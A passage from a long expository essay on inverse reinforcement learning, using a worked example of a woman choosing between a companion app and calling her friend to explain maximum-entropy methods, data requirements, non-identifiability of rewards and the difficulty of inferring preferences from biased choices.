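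They tested it on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated agents that were good but not optimal. Its estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. Speed has remained an obstacle, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a successor called ValueWalk.

### Maximum entropy

Drawing lots once between a life of chatting and a life of calling matched Ana's feature expectations, but so would chatting with probability 0.8 each evening, or calling every fifth evening if the observer ignores discounting. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the matching distribution over behaviour with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Any other choice would assume a pattern that the feature counts don't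 support. For Ana's ten evenings, with the number of chats as the only feature, this method gives an independent 0.8 chance of chatting each evening.

When actions have certain outcomes, the resulting formula gives each whole path ζ through the MDP the probability

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z,

where f(ζ) counts up the features along the path, θ is the list of reward weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7.

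The weights come from repeated small corrections. The slope of the likelihood with respect to each weight, its gradient, is

observed feature count − feature count expected under the current weights.

If the person does something more often than the model predicts, the weight on that feature rises. In Ana's example, the only feature is a chat. At a weight of zero, the model predicts five chats in ten evenings, but Ana had eight, so the gradient is 8 − 5 = 3. The table shows the corrections when each one adds half the gradient to the weight.

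| Weight on chatting | Expected chats in ten evenings | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | +3.00 |
| 1.50 | 8.18 | −0.18 |
| 1.41 | 8.04 | −0.04 |
| 1.39 | 8.01 | −0.01 |

The gradient reaches zero at ln 4, the same gap as before.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for a model that uses Ramachandran and Amir's formula at each junction and 72.4% for the fastest route. The gains are modest, and travel time alone accounts for most of what the drivers did.

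### When the person cannot know what happens next

The 2008 method handles chance outcomes only approximately. Suppose a call is worth +2 if Ana's friend answers and −2 if nobody does, with even odds, and chatting is worth 0. The two options are then equal on average. The approximation weights an action by the average of exp(reward) over its outcomes, which is (e² + e⁻²)/2 ≈ 3.8 for the call and 1 for the chat. It therefore predicts that Ana will call on 79% of evenings, because the exponential gives the good outcome more weight than the bad one. If she called on half of them, fitting the model would wrongly attribute to her a dislike of phone calls worth about −1.3.

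Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by letting each action depend only on what the person could know when taking it. Written with a discount factor, their solution is a pair of equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected value of V(next state)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions.

The chance of taking action a is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). These are the standard equations for solving an MDP, except that V(s) is a smoothed maximum of the Q values, somewhat higher than the largest Q value used in the standard version. For the uncertain phone call, Q is the plain average of +2 and −2, which is zero, so the model predicts calls on half the evenings.

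An algorithm works backwards from the last step to compute the values, then forwards to compute how often each feature is expected to occur. The gradient is again the observed counts minus the expected counts. Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) called this the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

In a test with a simulated helicopter, the method learned from five flawed attempts to hover. A controller built on the learned costs did at least as well as the demonstrations. A rival method, which searches for costs that make the demonstrations clearly the best behaviour, did poorly because no such costs existed. However, the flaws came from random noise added to an optimal controller, which matches the model's assumptions about error. A later section discusses people whose errors are consistently in one direction.

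Because of the smoothed maximum, the fitted rewards depend on whether the modeller treats a companion app as one option or several. Suppose the app offers text, voice, games and guided exercises, and Ana spends two of her eight app evenings on each. If the modeller lists all four as separate options, she chose each as often as the phone call, so all five options have the same fitted reward and no longer show her preference for the app. If the modeller lists the app as one option, the gap in fitted reward between the app and the call is 1.39 again, even though Ana's behaviour is the same in both cases.

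Ramachandran and Amir's formula has the opposite problem. It treats opening the app as one action however many modes the app has, so equally good routes can have different probabilities depending on where they branch. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a fault in a model of road networks, where the routes really are distinct. Before fitting anything, the modeller has to work out whether, for Ana, four modes of one app are four ways of spending an evening or one.

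### The same model in economics

Economists derive the Boltzmann formula from different assumptions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, each option has a reward that the observer can model plus a random *shock* that only the person sees, and the person always chooses the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, the probability of choosing each option follows the Boltzmann formula.

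Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and maximum-entropy IRL are equivalent when the average shock is zero and the scale of the shocks matches the weight on entropy. A given reward function and discount factor then produce the same values, policy and distribution of observed states and actions in both models. So no amount of this data can distinguish a person who has private reasons from one who chooses partly at random.

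The two communities also developed their own ways of estimating the model. John Rust's 1987 method solves the whole decision problem again for every trial set of parameters. Hotz and Miller's 1993 method converts the observed choice frequencies into differences in value, as ln(0.8/0.2) does for Ana.

Ana's fitted value is 1.39 under either explanation, but the difference matters to a developer who uses it. On the economists' reading, something about the two evenings made calling her friend the better choice, and she was right all ten times. An app that respected her choices would not intervene on those evenings. If she instead chooses erratically, the two calls were mistakes, and an app that tried to correct them would steer her away from her friend.

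### How much data the fit needs

Abbeel and Ng gave an early estimate of how much data is needed to match a person's performance. With two features and γ = 0.9, their formula implies that about 1,750 recorded trajectories are enough to come within 1 of Ana's value, on a scale that runs up to 10, with 95% confidence. Each trajectory covers many evenings, so Ana could not produce that many in a lifetime. The figure is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

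Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove tighter error bounds for maximum-entropy methods whose rewards are weighted sums of features. The squared error in the weights and the avoidable mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, both shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of independent trajectories. Earlier bounds on the mismatch shrank only as 1/√n, so reducing them tenfold took a hundred times as much data instead of ten times. When each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct, no method can improve on the new rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor.

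The error also grows with the number of features, and it is larger in directions where a change of weights barely affects behaviour. For Ana's single weight, the large-sample formula gives a typical error of

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)),

where p is her chance of chatting. At p = 0.8, ten evenings leave an error of about 0.8 on an estimate of 1.39. A hundred evenings reduce it to 0.25, and an error of 0.1 takes 625. If she chatted on 98% of evenings, it would take about 5,100, or 14 years. An observer would learn within a few weeks that such an Ana prefers the app, but hardly ever how strongly, because she so rarely does anything else.

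Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's upper bounds hold even if the model is wrong, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting weights within that wrong model. If Ana calls whenever her friend is free, and the state doesn't include whether the friend is free, observing more evenings will make the estimate of 1.39 more precise, but it will still poorly describe someone who would rather call. The theory also assumes that a single set of weights is best, which is often false for reasons the next section explains.

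When outcomes are uncertain, maximum likelihood should use data more efficiently than maximum causal entropy, but its objective can have several peaks, and a search may stop at one that isn't the highest. The maximum causal entropy objective has only one peak. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be efficient in both data and computation, and they have not tested their results on real data.

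### What a conversation would have to supply

The taxi study had almost ideal inputs. Its states were more than 300,000 road segments from a map, and a given turn at a junction always led to the same road. The researchers described routes by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns, and pooled the drivers' trips to learn one set of weights for all of them. Hussain's lecture slides on the study, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list known transitions, a linear reward and hand-crafted features among its limitations. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009) went on to preliminary experiments on how people use their time, which is closer to Ana's case.

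For a conversation, the state would have to include what Ana and the app have said, as well as her mood and events outside the app. A developer would have to simplify this drastically. Even sorting messages into ten types and keeping only the last five gives 100,000 possible states. In the earlier example, a month of Ana's use contained 600 replies, so she would visit fewer than one state in a hundred. Pooling many users' data would help, but it would require assuming that they want similar things. The log also records an evening on the phone and an evening asleep in the same way, as an evening without use.

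Half of the transition probabilities are unusually easy to estimate because the developer can sample the app's replies to any message, although every update to the app changes these probabilities. The other half concern the user's friend, job and sleep, which the developer can't sample in the same way.

Ana chooses according to what she expects to happen, which may differ from what would happen. Suppose the observer already knows that Ana values an answered call at 3 and an unanswered one at 0, and that her friend answers three times in four. A call is then worth 2.25 on average, and the gap of 1.39 puts a chat with the app at 3.64, above even an answered call. But if Ana believes that her friend answers only one time in five, she expects a call to be worth 0.6, and the same gap puts a chat at 1.99. She would then rather talk to her friend than to the app, and chats because she thinks her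 friend probably won't answer.

The designer has to choose which features the reward depends on. Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward in driving is perhaps our "personal happiness", and that the practical problem is to express happiness as a function of the states. A map already provides motorway miles, but for a conversation the designer has to decide that feeling understood matters and then find a way to detect it in text. If the features include minutes of chat and signs of relief but nothing about the following day, the fitted weights can't express a preference for waking up less lonely. Neural networks can learn features from the data instead, and The Gradient describes several early examples. They reduce the manual work, but they can only use what the log records, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees do not extend to them.

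The last input is a model of the person, which consists of a discount factor, a coefficient α and the assumption that choices follow the Boltzmann formula. Ramachandran and Amir also explicitly assume that the person pursues reward instead of exploring, and that her policy doesn't change over time. Someone who has just installed a companion app is exploring, so her choices in the first week reflect curiosity as much as preference. Her policy may also change, as people's feelings about the warmer chatbot did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A single reward function fitted to all four weeks would average over that change, unless the state recorded how long each person had been using the app.

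## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Suppose an observer could watch Ana for as many evenings as they liked, knew every transition probability in her life, and knew that, apart from random noise, she always chose what was best by her own standards. The observer still couldn't recover her reward function, because many different ones would fit her choices. Biased choices would add further ambiguity.

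If there is no noise, a reward of zero everywhere still fits, because it makes every policy optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever a person does in each state and 0 for everything else also fits, whoever the person is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer.

Noise in Ana's choices helps an observer narrow down her reward function. A Boltzmann-rational Ana with a reward of zero would chat on half her evenings, so an observer who sees her chat on 80% of them can rule out that reward. Cao and colleagues assume this kind of noise and work out exactly which reward functions still fit the behaviour.

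### A reward function for every guess about the future

Taking the logarithm of the choice probability in the maximum causal entropy model, exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and solving for the reward gives, with a general noise level λ,

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × expected value of v(s′).

Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s. Its logarithm is 0 for an action Ana always takes, −0.22 for one she takes 80% of the time and −1.61 for one she takes 20% of the time. The noise level λ is the inverse of the coefficient α from the earlier fit. With λ set to 1, the gap between those last two numbers is 1.39, as before. v(s) is the value of the state she is in, counting everything that follows. The last term is the discounted average value of the state s′ that the action leads to.

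The observer knows everything in this formula except v. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever number the observer assigns to each state as v, exactly one reward function has those numbers as its values and produces the observed policy. Kang gives a short proof that changing v leaves behaviour the same, because it raises or lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount and so doesn't affect the choice between them.

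With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to infer. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n undetermined. One of these is harmless because it only adds the same constant to every reward. In the earlier example with 100,000 conversation states, even perfect knowledge of a user's behaviour would leave 100,000 numbers undetermined.

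More data can't fill this gap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to continuous states and actions, but their fast learning rates apply only to differences in reward that behaviour can reveal. They also describe a second source of ambiguity, that behaviour carries no information about situations the person never reaches. If Ana has never lived near her friend, her behaviour can't show how much she would like it.

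### Paying in advance for being connected

Suppose Ana is either withdrawn or connected each evening. When she is withdrawn, calling her friend leaves her connected the next evening with probability 0.8, and chatting with the app never does. When she is connected, she is withdrawn the next evening whatever she does. Her discount factor is 0.9. With unlimited observation, the observer knows that she chats on 80% of the evenings when she is withdrawn and on half of those when she is connected.

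If v is zero in both states, the formula gives a chat 1.39 more reward than a call on a withdrawn evening. Under this reward function, Ana mildly prefers the app and values being connected no more than being withdrawn.

Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 how to turn one such reward function into others. In potential shaping, the modeller picks a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds

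γ × expected value of Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. In Cao and colleagues' formula, this amounts to replacing v with v − Φ. For a person with Boltzmann noise, shaping is the only ambiguity in rewards that depend on state and action. As Kang notes, economists have known this since a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

Suppose the potential is 10 when Ana is connected and 0 when she is withdrawn. On a withdrawn evening, the reward for a call rises by 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, and the reward for a chat stays the same. On a connected evening, the reward for either action falls by 10. Calling on a withdrawn evening therefore adds 7.2 tonight but brings an 80% chance of losing 10 tomorrow, which is an expected loss of 7.2 after discounting. The two cancel, so Ana still chats on 80% of withdrawn evenings, even though the new reward function describes someone who loves phone calls and finds the connected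 evenings that follow miserable.

A potential of −10 reverses the signs. A call then carries an extra penalty of 7.2, and being connected has a reward of 10. These rewards describe an Ana who finds calling hard and would be much happier if she did it. A developer would want to treat her very differently from the Ana who doesn't care, but the two behave identically.

### When the friend moves away

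If the transitions and discount factor stay the same, it doesn't matter which of these reward functions the observer picks, because they all rank the possible policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behaviour in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and call the ambiguity "unproblematic" in that setting. The guarantee is weaker for a person who never errs, because her behaviour shows which policies are best but usually not how the others compare.

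Suppose the friend moves away, and the chance that a call leaves Ana connected falls from 0.8 to 0.1. With a potential of 10, the right addition to the reward for a call would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. But the observer stored the learned reward function as a list of numbers, so the addition is still 7.2. That is 6.3 too much, and nothing cancels the excess. The table shows how someone with each reward function would behave before and after the move.

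| Potential on being connected | Reward for a call, minus a chat | Value of being connected, minus being withdrawn | Calls on withdrawn evenings, before | Calls on withdrawn evenings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | +5.81 | −10 | 20% | 99% |
| −10 | −8.59 | +10 | 20% | 0.05% |

The third column gives values before the move. A fitting algorithm will choose one of these rows because of its prior or its penalty on large rewards, neither of which is based on information about Ana.

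This undermines IRL's main advantage over imitation, which was that a reward function would still apply when the environment changed. Adding an assistant changes the environment. Suppose the app starts arranging visits from the friend, so that a chat leaves Ana connected with probability 0.8. The value of a chat then rises by 7.2 for the Ana who values connection, stays the same for the one who doesn't care, and falls by 7.2 for the third. We can't tell from the old record which of them is using the app.

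Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee fails after any change in the transitions, even a tiny one in a single state. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Two reward functions that fit the behaviour in the old environment can have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new one.

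The result is this severe because the potential can be any size. If the chance of connecting fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, the error in the value of a call would be 0.09 with a potential of 10, which hardly matters, but 9 with a potential of 1,000, far more than the original gap of 1.39. A developer who assumes that no evening is worth hundreds of times more than another can therefore tolerate small changes in that chance. But potentials of only 10 were enough to produce the predictions in the table, so the assumption helps little with a larger change, such as a friend moving away.

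Changing the discount factor causes the same problem if Ana's actions affect what happens next. Suppose the developer sets γ = 0.99 so that the app looks further ahead than Ana does. The app would then be using the reward function outside the setting where it was learned, and the right addition for a call would be 7.92 instead of 7.2.

The reward function is more ambiguous still if the reward can depend on how an action turns out. Suppose the average reward from a call is 2.4. Ana might get 3 if the call leaves her connected and 0 if it doesn't, or 2.4 in either case, or 0 if it does and 12 if it doesn't. All three average 2.4 when the chance of connecting is 0.8, so they produce the same behaviour. After the friend moves, the chance falls to 0.1 and the averages become 0.3, 2.4 and 10.8.

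### Watching the same person in a second environment

An observer who keeps watching after the move can tell the three reward functions apart within a few weeks by the differences in the last column of the table. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the observer sees noisy-rational behaviour under the same reward function in two settings with different transitions, discount factors or both. If the settings are different enough, the behaviour determines the reward function up to a constant, so adding a constant is the only shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged in both.

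*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into one that a computer can check. For each action a, Pₐ and P′ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities in the two settings. The blocks I − γPₐ and I − γ′P′ₐ are placed side by side, and the results for all actions are stacked into one matrix. With n states, the reward function is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, its number of linearly independent rows, is 2n − 1. For Ana before and after the move, the matrix has four rows, two of them identical, and its rank is 3, as required for two states.

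The condition held in all 100 randomly generated cases that Rolland and colleagues tried, with 18 states and five actions. But random environments differ in every respect, while most events in a person's life change only a few things. The friend's move doesn't affect how Ana gets tired, for example, so observing her both before and after it wouldn't reveal a potential that depends on being rested.

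Passing the check may not be enough in practice either. If the chance of connecting fell from 0.80 to 0.79, the rank would still be 3, but the Ana who values connection would call on 18.8% of withdrawn evenings instead of 20%. Telling those figures apart with reasonable confidence would take about 4,000 evenings, or eleven years. Cao and colleagues note more generally that when two environments are nearly alike, errors in the estimated policies and transitions can make the answer unreliable.

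Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person in an environment that varies over time, as long as the reward stays fixed and the person adapts to each change. Moving house, retiring or losing a partner would change Ana's environment enough, but events that large may also change what she wants. She would also need time to learn the new probabilities. If she kept calling for a month because she hadn't yet realised how rarely it now helped, the observer would misread those calls.

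The developer can create smaller changes through the app. Suppose a new version encourages people to make plans, and one chat in five then leaves Ana connected. If she doesn't care about connection, she will still call on 20% of withdrawn evenings. If she values it and finds calls hard, she will call on only 2%, because chatting is now an easier way to get it. This is much more practical than waiting for a friend to move, but the developer has to know whether Ana is connected on a given evening, which the chat log may not show, and Ana has to notice that chats have started to help.

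Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state, an observer can't determine the reward function, however many people or environments they see. For example, Ana can't influence the weather, so the observer can't tell from her choices how much she enjoys a sunny evening in itself.

This is less of a problem than it seems, because an assistant that can't influence the weather doesn't need to know how Ana feels about it. In a simulated grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues never recovered the reward function, but after watching agents under four different wind patterns, they could compute the best policy for any other pattern. In general, this works when watching someone in the new environment would rule out no further reward functions. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when an assistant could influence something that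 Ana can't. If her friend sometimes rings unprompted, her behaviour won't show how much she likes it, but an app that could remind him to ring would need to know.

### Two discount factors, or a last evening

In theory, the discount factor can change instead of the environment. Suppose Ana has a twin with the same reward function who cares only about tonight (γ = 0). If neither of them values connection, the twin chats on 80% of withdrawn evenings, as Ana does. If they both value connection and dread calls, the twin chats on 99.98%, because the dread is immediate and the twin gives no weight to the later benefit. Comparing Ana with the twin shows how much of her willingness to call comes from looking ahead.

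Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough when the available actions lead to sufficiently different places, a condition that Ana's small world meets. But the observer has to know both discount factors, and real people don't have a twin who values the same things and differs only in patience. Ana may be less patient when she is tired or drunk, but she probably also enjoys different things then.

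A known end date can also help identify the reward function. On the last evening there is no future to consider, so choices reflect immediate reward, and the future gradually counts for less as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that one person's behaviour over a fixed period can determine a reward function that stays constant over time, if her actions lead to varied enough paths and the observer knows what the final state is worth. An eight-week support programme has a fixed end, but Ana's friendship continues after it. The worth of the final state therefore depends on how much she values the friendship from then on, which is part of what the observer wanted to find out.

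### Assuming part of the answer

The remaining remedies need no second environment because they rule out some reward functions in advance. A common one is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on what the person does there. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in one environment then determines the reward up to a constant, if the actions differ enough in where they lead. This is the same condition as the one for two discount factors.

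Ana meets it, but the result is odd. If calls and chats are equally pleasant in themselves, she can only be avoiding calls because of where they lead, so the value of being connected must be 1.93 lower than that of being withdrawn. An app that acted on this result would help her stay withdrawn. The assumption rules out a person who wants the result of an action but finds the action itself hard, which is common in depression and social anxiety.

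The assumption that reward depends on the state alone is partly testable. On connected evenings, both of Ana's actions lead to the same state, so a reward of this kind predicts that she will choose each half the time, as she does in this made-up example. If she had chatted on 70% of connected evenings, no such reward function would have fitted.

Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to tell a person's behaviour from an imitator's, and aims to learn the reward and the potential separately. Kang shows that it succeeds only if the reward depends on the state alone, every action has one certain outcome, the states are suitably linked and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. The second condition fails if, for example, a phone call works only four times in five.

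Economists usually follow Magnac and Thesmar and fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, engine replacement is the anchor, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model. Behaviour then determines all the other rewards. For Ana, a developer might set the reward for chatting to 0 on every evening, which gives a call on a withdrawn evening a reward of −1.72. If a chat on a connected evening is really worth 5, the reward for the call is −5.32.

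Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is fair for one environment, where both versions fit equally well. But after the friend's move, the first version predicts calls on 16% of withdrawn evenings and the second on less than 1%. The modeller can look up the price of an engine, but an hour's conversation with an app has no such price.

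A developer can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. The fewer the features, the easier the reward is to determine. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a model of a firm's investment with 400 states. Watching the firm in two environments did not determine an unrestricted reward function, but it exactly determined one built from three features that accountants already record (sales, existing capital and new investment). For Ana, the features would have to include both the effort of calling and the value of being connected. Leaving out the effort would repeat the mistake of the reward that depends on state alone.

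### Pooling people

If one person's life doesn't vary enough, an app with many users can compare people whose circumstances differ. The theorems also apply to several people, but only if everyone has the same reward function and, in the form given here, the same amount of noise. The taxi drivers may come close to meeting these conditions, but an app's users probably don't.

Suppose Ana values connection and dreads calls, as in the table's last row. Her friend still lives nearby, so a call works with probability 0.8, and she calls on 20% of withdrawn evenings. Ben mildly prefers the app and doesn't care about connection. His friend lives far away, so a call works with probability 0.1, but he also calls on 20% of withdrawn evenings. On connected evenings, both chat half the time. Only one reward function, apart from a constant, fits both users perfectly, and it is Ben's. A developer who assumes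 that they share a reward function will therefore conclude that Ana doesn't care about connection.

A difference in two people's values is easier to detect when each state offers more actions. Cao and colleagues' system has one equation for each action in each state, but only two unknowns for each state. With ten actions per state, there are five times as many equations as unknowns, and usually no single reward function will fit two people with different values. The developer would then know that something in the model is wrong, but the cause could be a difference in what the two people want, a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition probability.

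## Inferring what people want when their choices are biased

In every model fitted so far, Ana's mistakes were random, and she still chose the better option more often than the worse one. Such a model can't describe someone who puts off a phone call night after night and wishes each morning that she had made it. To infer what this person values, an observer needs some idea of how her wants lead to actions and how they regularly fail to.

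### The planner as a second unknown

The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The planner covers everything about how a person chooses, including her patience, her beliefs about what will happen and her slips. The algorithms described earlier assume a planner, usually a noisy but otherwise rational one, and solve for the reward R. An observer who doesn't know the planner has to infer both the planner and R from the policy π alone.

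Suppose an evening of chatting is worth 2 to Ana at once. A call is worth −1 at once, because she finds dialling hard, and 5 the next day. Leaving out ordinary discounting, the call is worth 4 in total, which is 2 more than the chat. But Ana has present bias, so when evening comes she multiplies the value of everything later than tonight by a factor b between 0 and 1. The chat is then worth 2 to her and the call −1 + 5b, a gap of 3 − 5b in favour of chatting. If b is about 0.32, the gap is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and, with α = 1, she chats on 80% of evenings, even though calling is better by her own long-run values.

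A rational Ana who expects a call to bring her only 1.61 tomorrow has the same gap, since 2 − (−1 + 1.61) = 1.39. She and the biased Ana behave identically every evening, so an observer can't tell them apart, however long they watch. An app that made calls easier to start would help the biased Ana but would be a nuisance to the rational one.

Suppose Ana has to decide today how to spend tomorrow evening and can't change her mind. For the present-biased Ana, both options are in the future, so b applies to the chat as well. The chat is worth 2b ≈ 0.65 and the call 4b ≈ 1.29, and she picks the chat only 34% of the time. The rational Ana still picks it 80% of the time. A third Ana, who is impatient but consistent and discounts each day by γ = 0.32, picks it at a rate between those two.

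| Explanation | What a call brings the next day | Chats, choosing on the evening | Chats, choosing a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, b = 0.32 | 5 | 80% | 34% |
| Rational, expects little from a call | 1.61 | 80% | 80% |
| Impatient but consistent, γ = 0.32 | 5 | 80% | 61% |

If Ana is present-biased, about six choices made a day ahead would, on average, favour that explanation over low expectations by 20 to 1. Ruling out plain impatience with the same confidence would take about twenty choices. A choice made a day ahead also shows which option is better by her long-run values, even if the observer doesn't know b, because b reduces the value of both options by the same factor.

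All of this assumes that Ana has this particular bias. Her record would look the same if she were rational, expected little from calls, and got a pleasure worth about 2 from making the plan. It would also look the same if, when planning ahead, she imagined calls to be easier than they are. In that case her plans would be mistaken, and her evening choices would be the better guide to her interests.

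### Any reward function fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for the observer, who knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't add anything. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return that policy whatever the reward function is. For example, Ana might care only about collecting stamps but be so bad at it that she spends her evenings exactly as observed.

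This is a worse problem than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which an observer can often remove by watching a rational person in a second environment. If the planner can be anything, a second environment doesn't help, because we can always choose a planner that fits the behaviour there too.

The assistant can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously, either. Drawing on a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy an assistant follows, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its shortfall at least half of the worst possible. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive how things ought to be from how they are without a further premise.

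### Why simple explanations don't help

Results like this are common in learning theory, and people usually respond to them with Occam's razor. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but a learner that picks simple curves still does well. An observer might likewise pick the simplest pair of planner and reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. They point to three useless pairs that are very simple by this measure:

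- The planner ignores its input and always returns Ana's policy, and the reward is zero everywhere. Ana wants nothing, and an assistant has no reason to do anything for her.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for everything else. Ana is perfectly rational, and her evenings are already exactly as she wants them.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for everything else. Ana hates everything she does, and an assistant should stop her doing it.

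Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Ana's policy has 10,000 lines. If a pair fits her behaviour, running its planner on its reward function reproduces that policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than 10,000 lines. Each of the three useless pairs is the policy's program plus a few lines, so all three are close in length to the shortest pair that fits her behaviour.

A realistic pair, by contrast, has to describe what Ana values and exactly how she falls short of it in each kind of situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include details like these, as well as judgements about which choices count as mistakes. Such judgements differ between cultures and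 even within one person over time. The policy doesn't contain these judgements, so the realistic pair should be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support this step with examples and present it as a conjecture.

The *reversed pair* is a problem even if the conjecture is wrong. Changing the sign of every reward in the true pair (p, R), and having the planner change the signs back before it plans, gives (−p, −R), which produces exactly the same behaviour. In Ana's case, a chat is now worth −2, while a call is worth +1 tonight and −5 tomorrow. She is now trying to make her life as bad as possible, but does so imperfectly because of present bias. She still chats on 80% of evenings, and on 34% when she chooses a day ahead. An assistant that accepted the reversed pair would conclude that calls are worse for her than chats by 2, and would discourage calls. The two programs differ by only a couple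 of minus signs, so a preference for short programs gives no good reason to choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a less contrived case. Alice, playing poker against Bob, holds a full house and calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, from the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe, from his confident manner, that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both make her choice sensible. Knowing how she reached her decision could show which one she has, if an observer could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which about Bob. Watching her play other hands would also help, but it relies on many assumptions about how people behave, which we usually make without noticing.

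### What the argument leaves open

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a programming language in which the realistic pair for Ana is the single symbol "0", making it one of the simplest pairs in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as changing a sign or picking the largest number take only a few symbols. They note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

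This is a real gap in the proof, but it doesn't help a developer much. To design a language in which Ana's true pair is short, the developer would already have to know a lot about that pair. They would then be putting the missing assumption about her values and mistakes into the language instead of the algorithm.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the zero-reward pair is still among the simplest, and so are the other two if the planner has access to the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each useless pair has one trivially simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures of them.

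A better reply is that developers can limit themselves to planners with biases that psychologists and economists have described in some detail, such as present bias, overconfidence and loss aversion. Armstrong and Mindermann would not object, since they hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will be enough to infer what people want. They call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone can't supply them. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree.

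So the theorem rules out a general-purpose learner that could infer people's values from data alone, however much data it had. A model with a few well-chosen assumptions might still work, but the only way to find out is to try such models.

### Building known biases into the model

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred preferences while allowing for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Their simulated people walk through a small town looking for lunch and choose between a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the doughnuts can be tempting when someone is nearby.

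The model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its size. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, which is less than $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44, while $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23. A person who discounts this way therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 once it is available immediately.

Unlike a *naive* planner, a *sophisticated* one foresees the change of mind. In the simulated town, the naive walker sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A naive Ana would expect a 34% chance of chatting tomorrow, but the actual chance would be 80%. A sophisticated Ana might ask her friend to ring at eight, so that she won't have to dial. That request is good evidence of what she wants, but an observer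 who only counted chats and calls would miss it.

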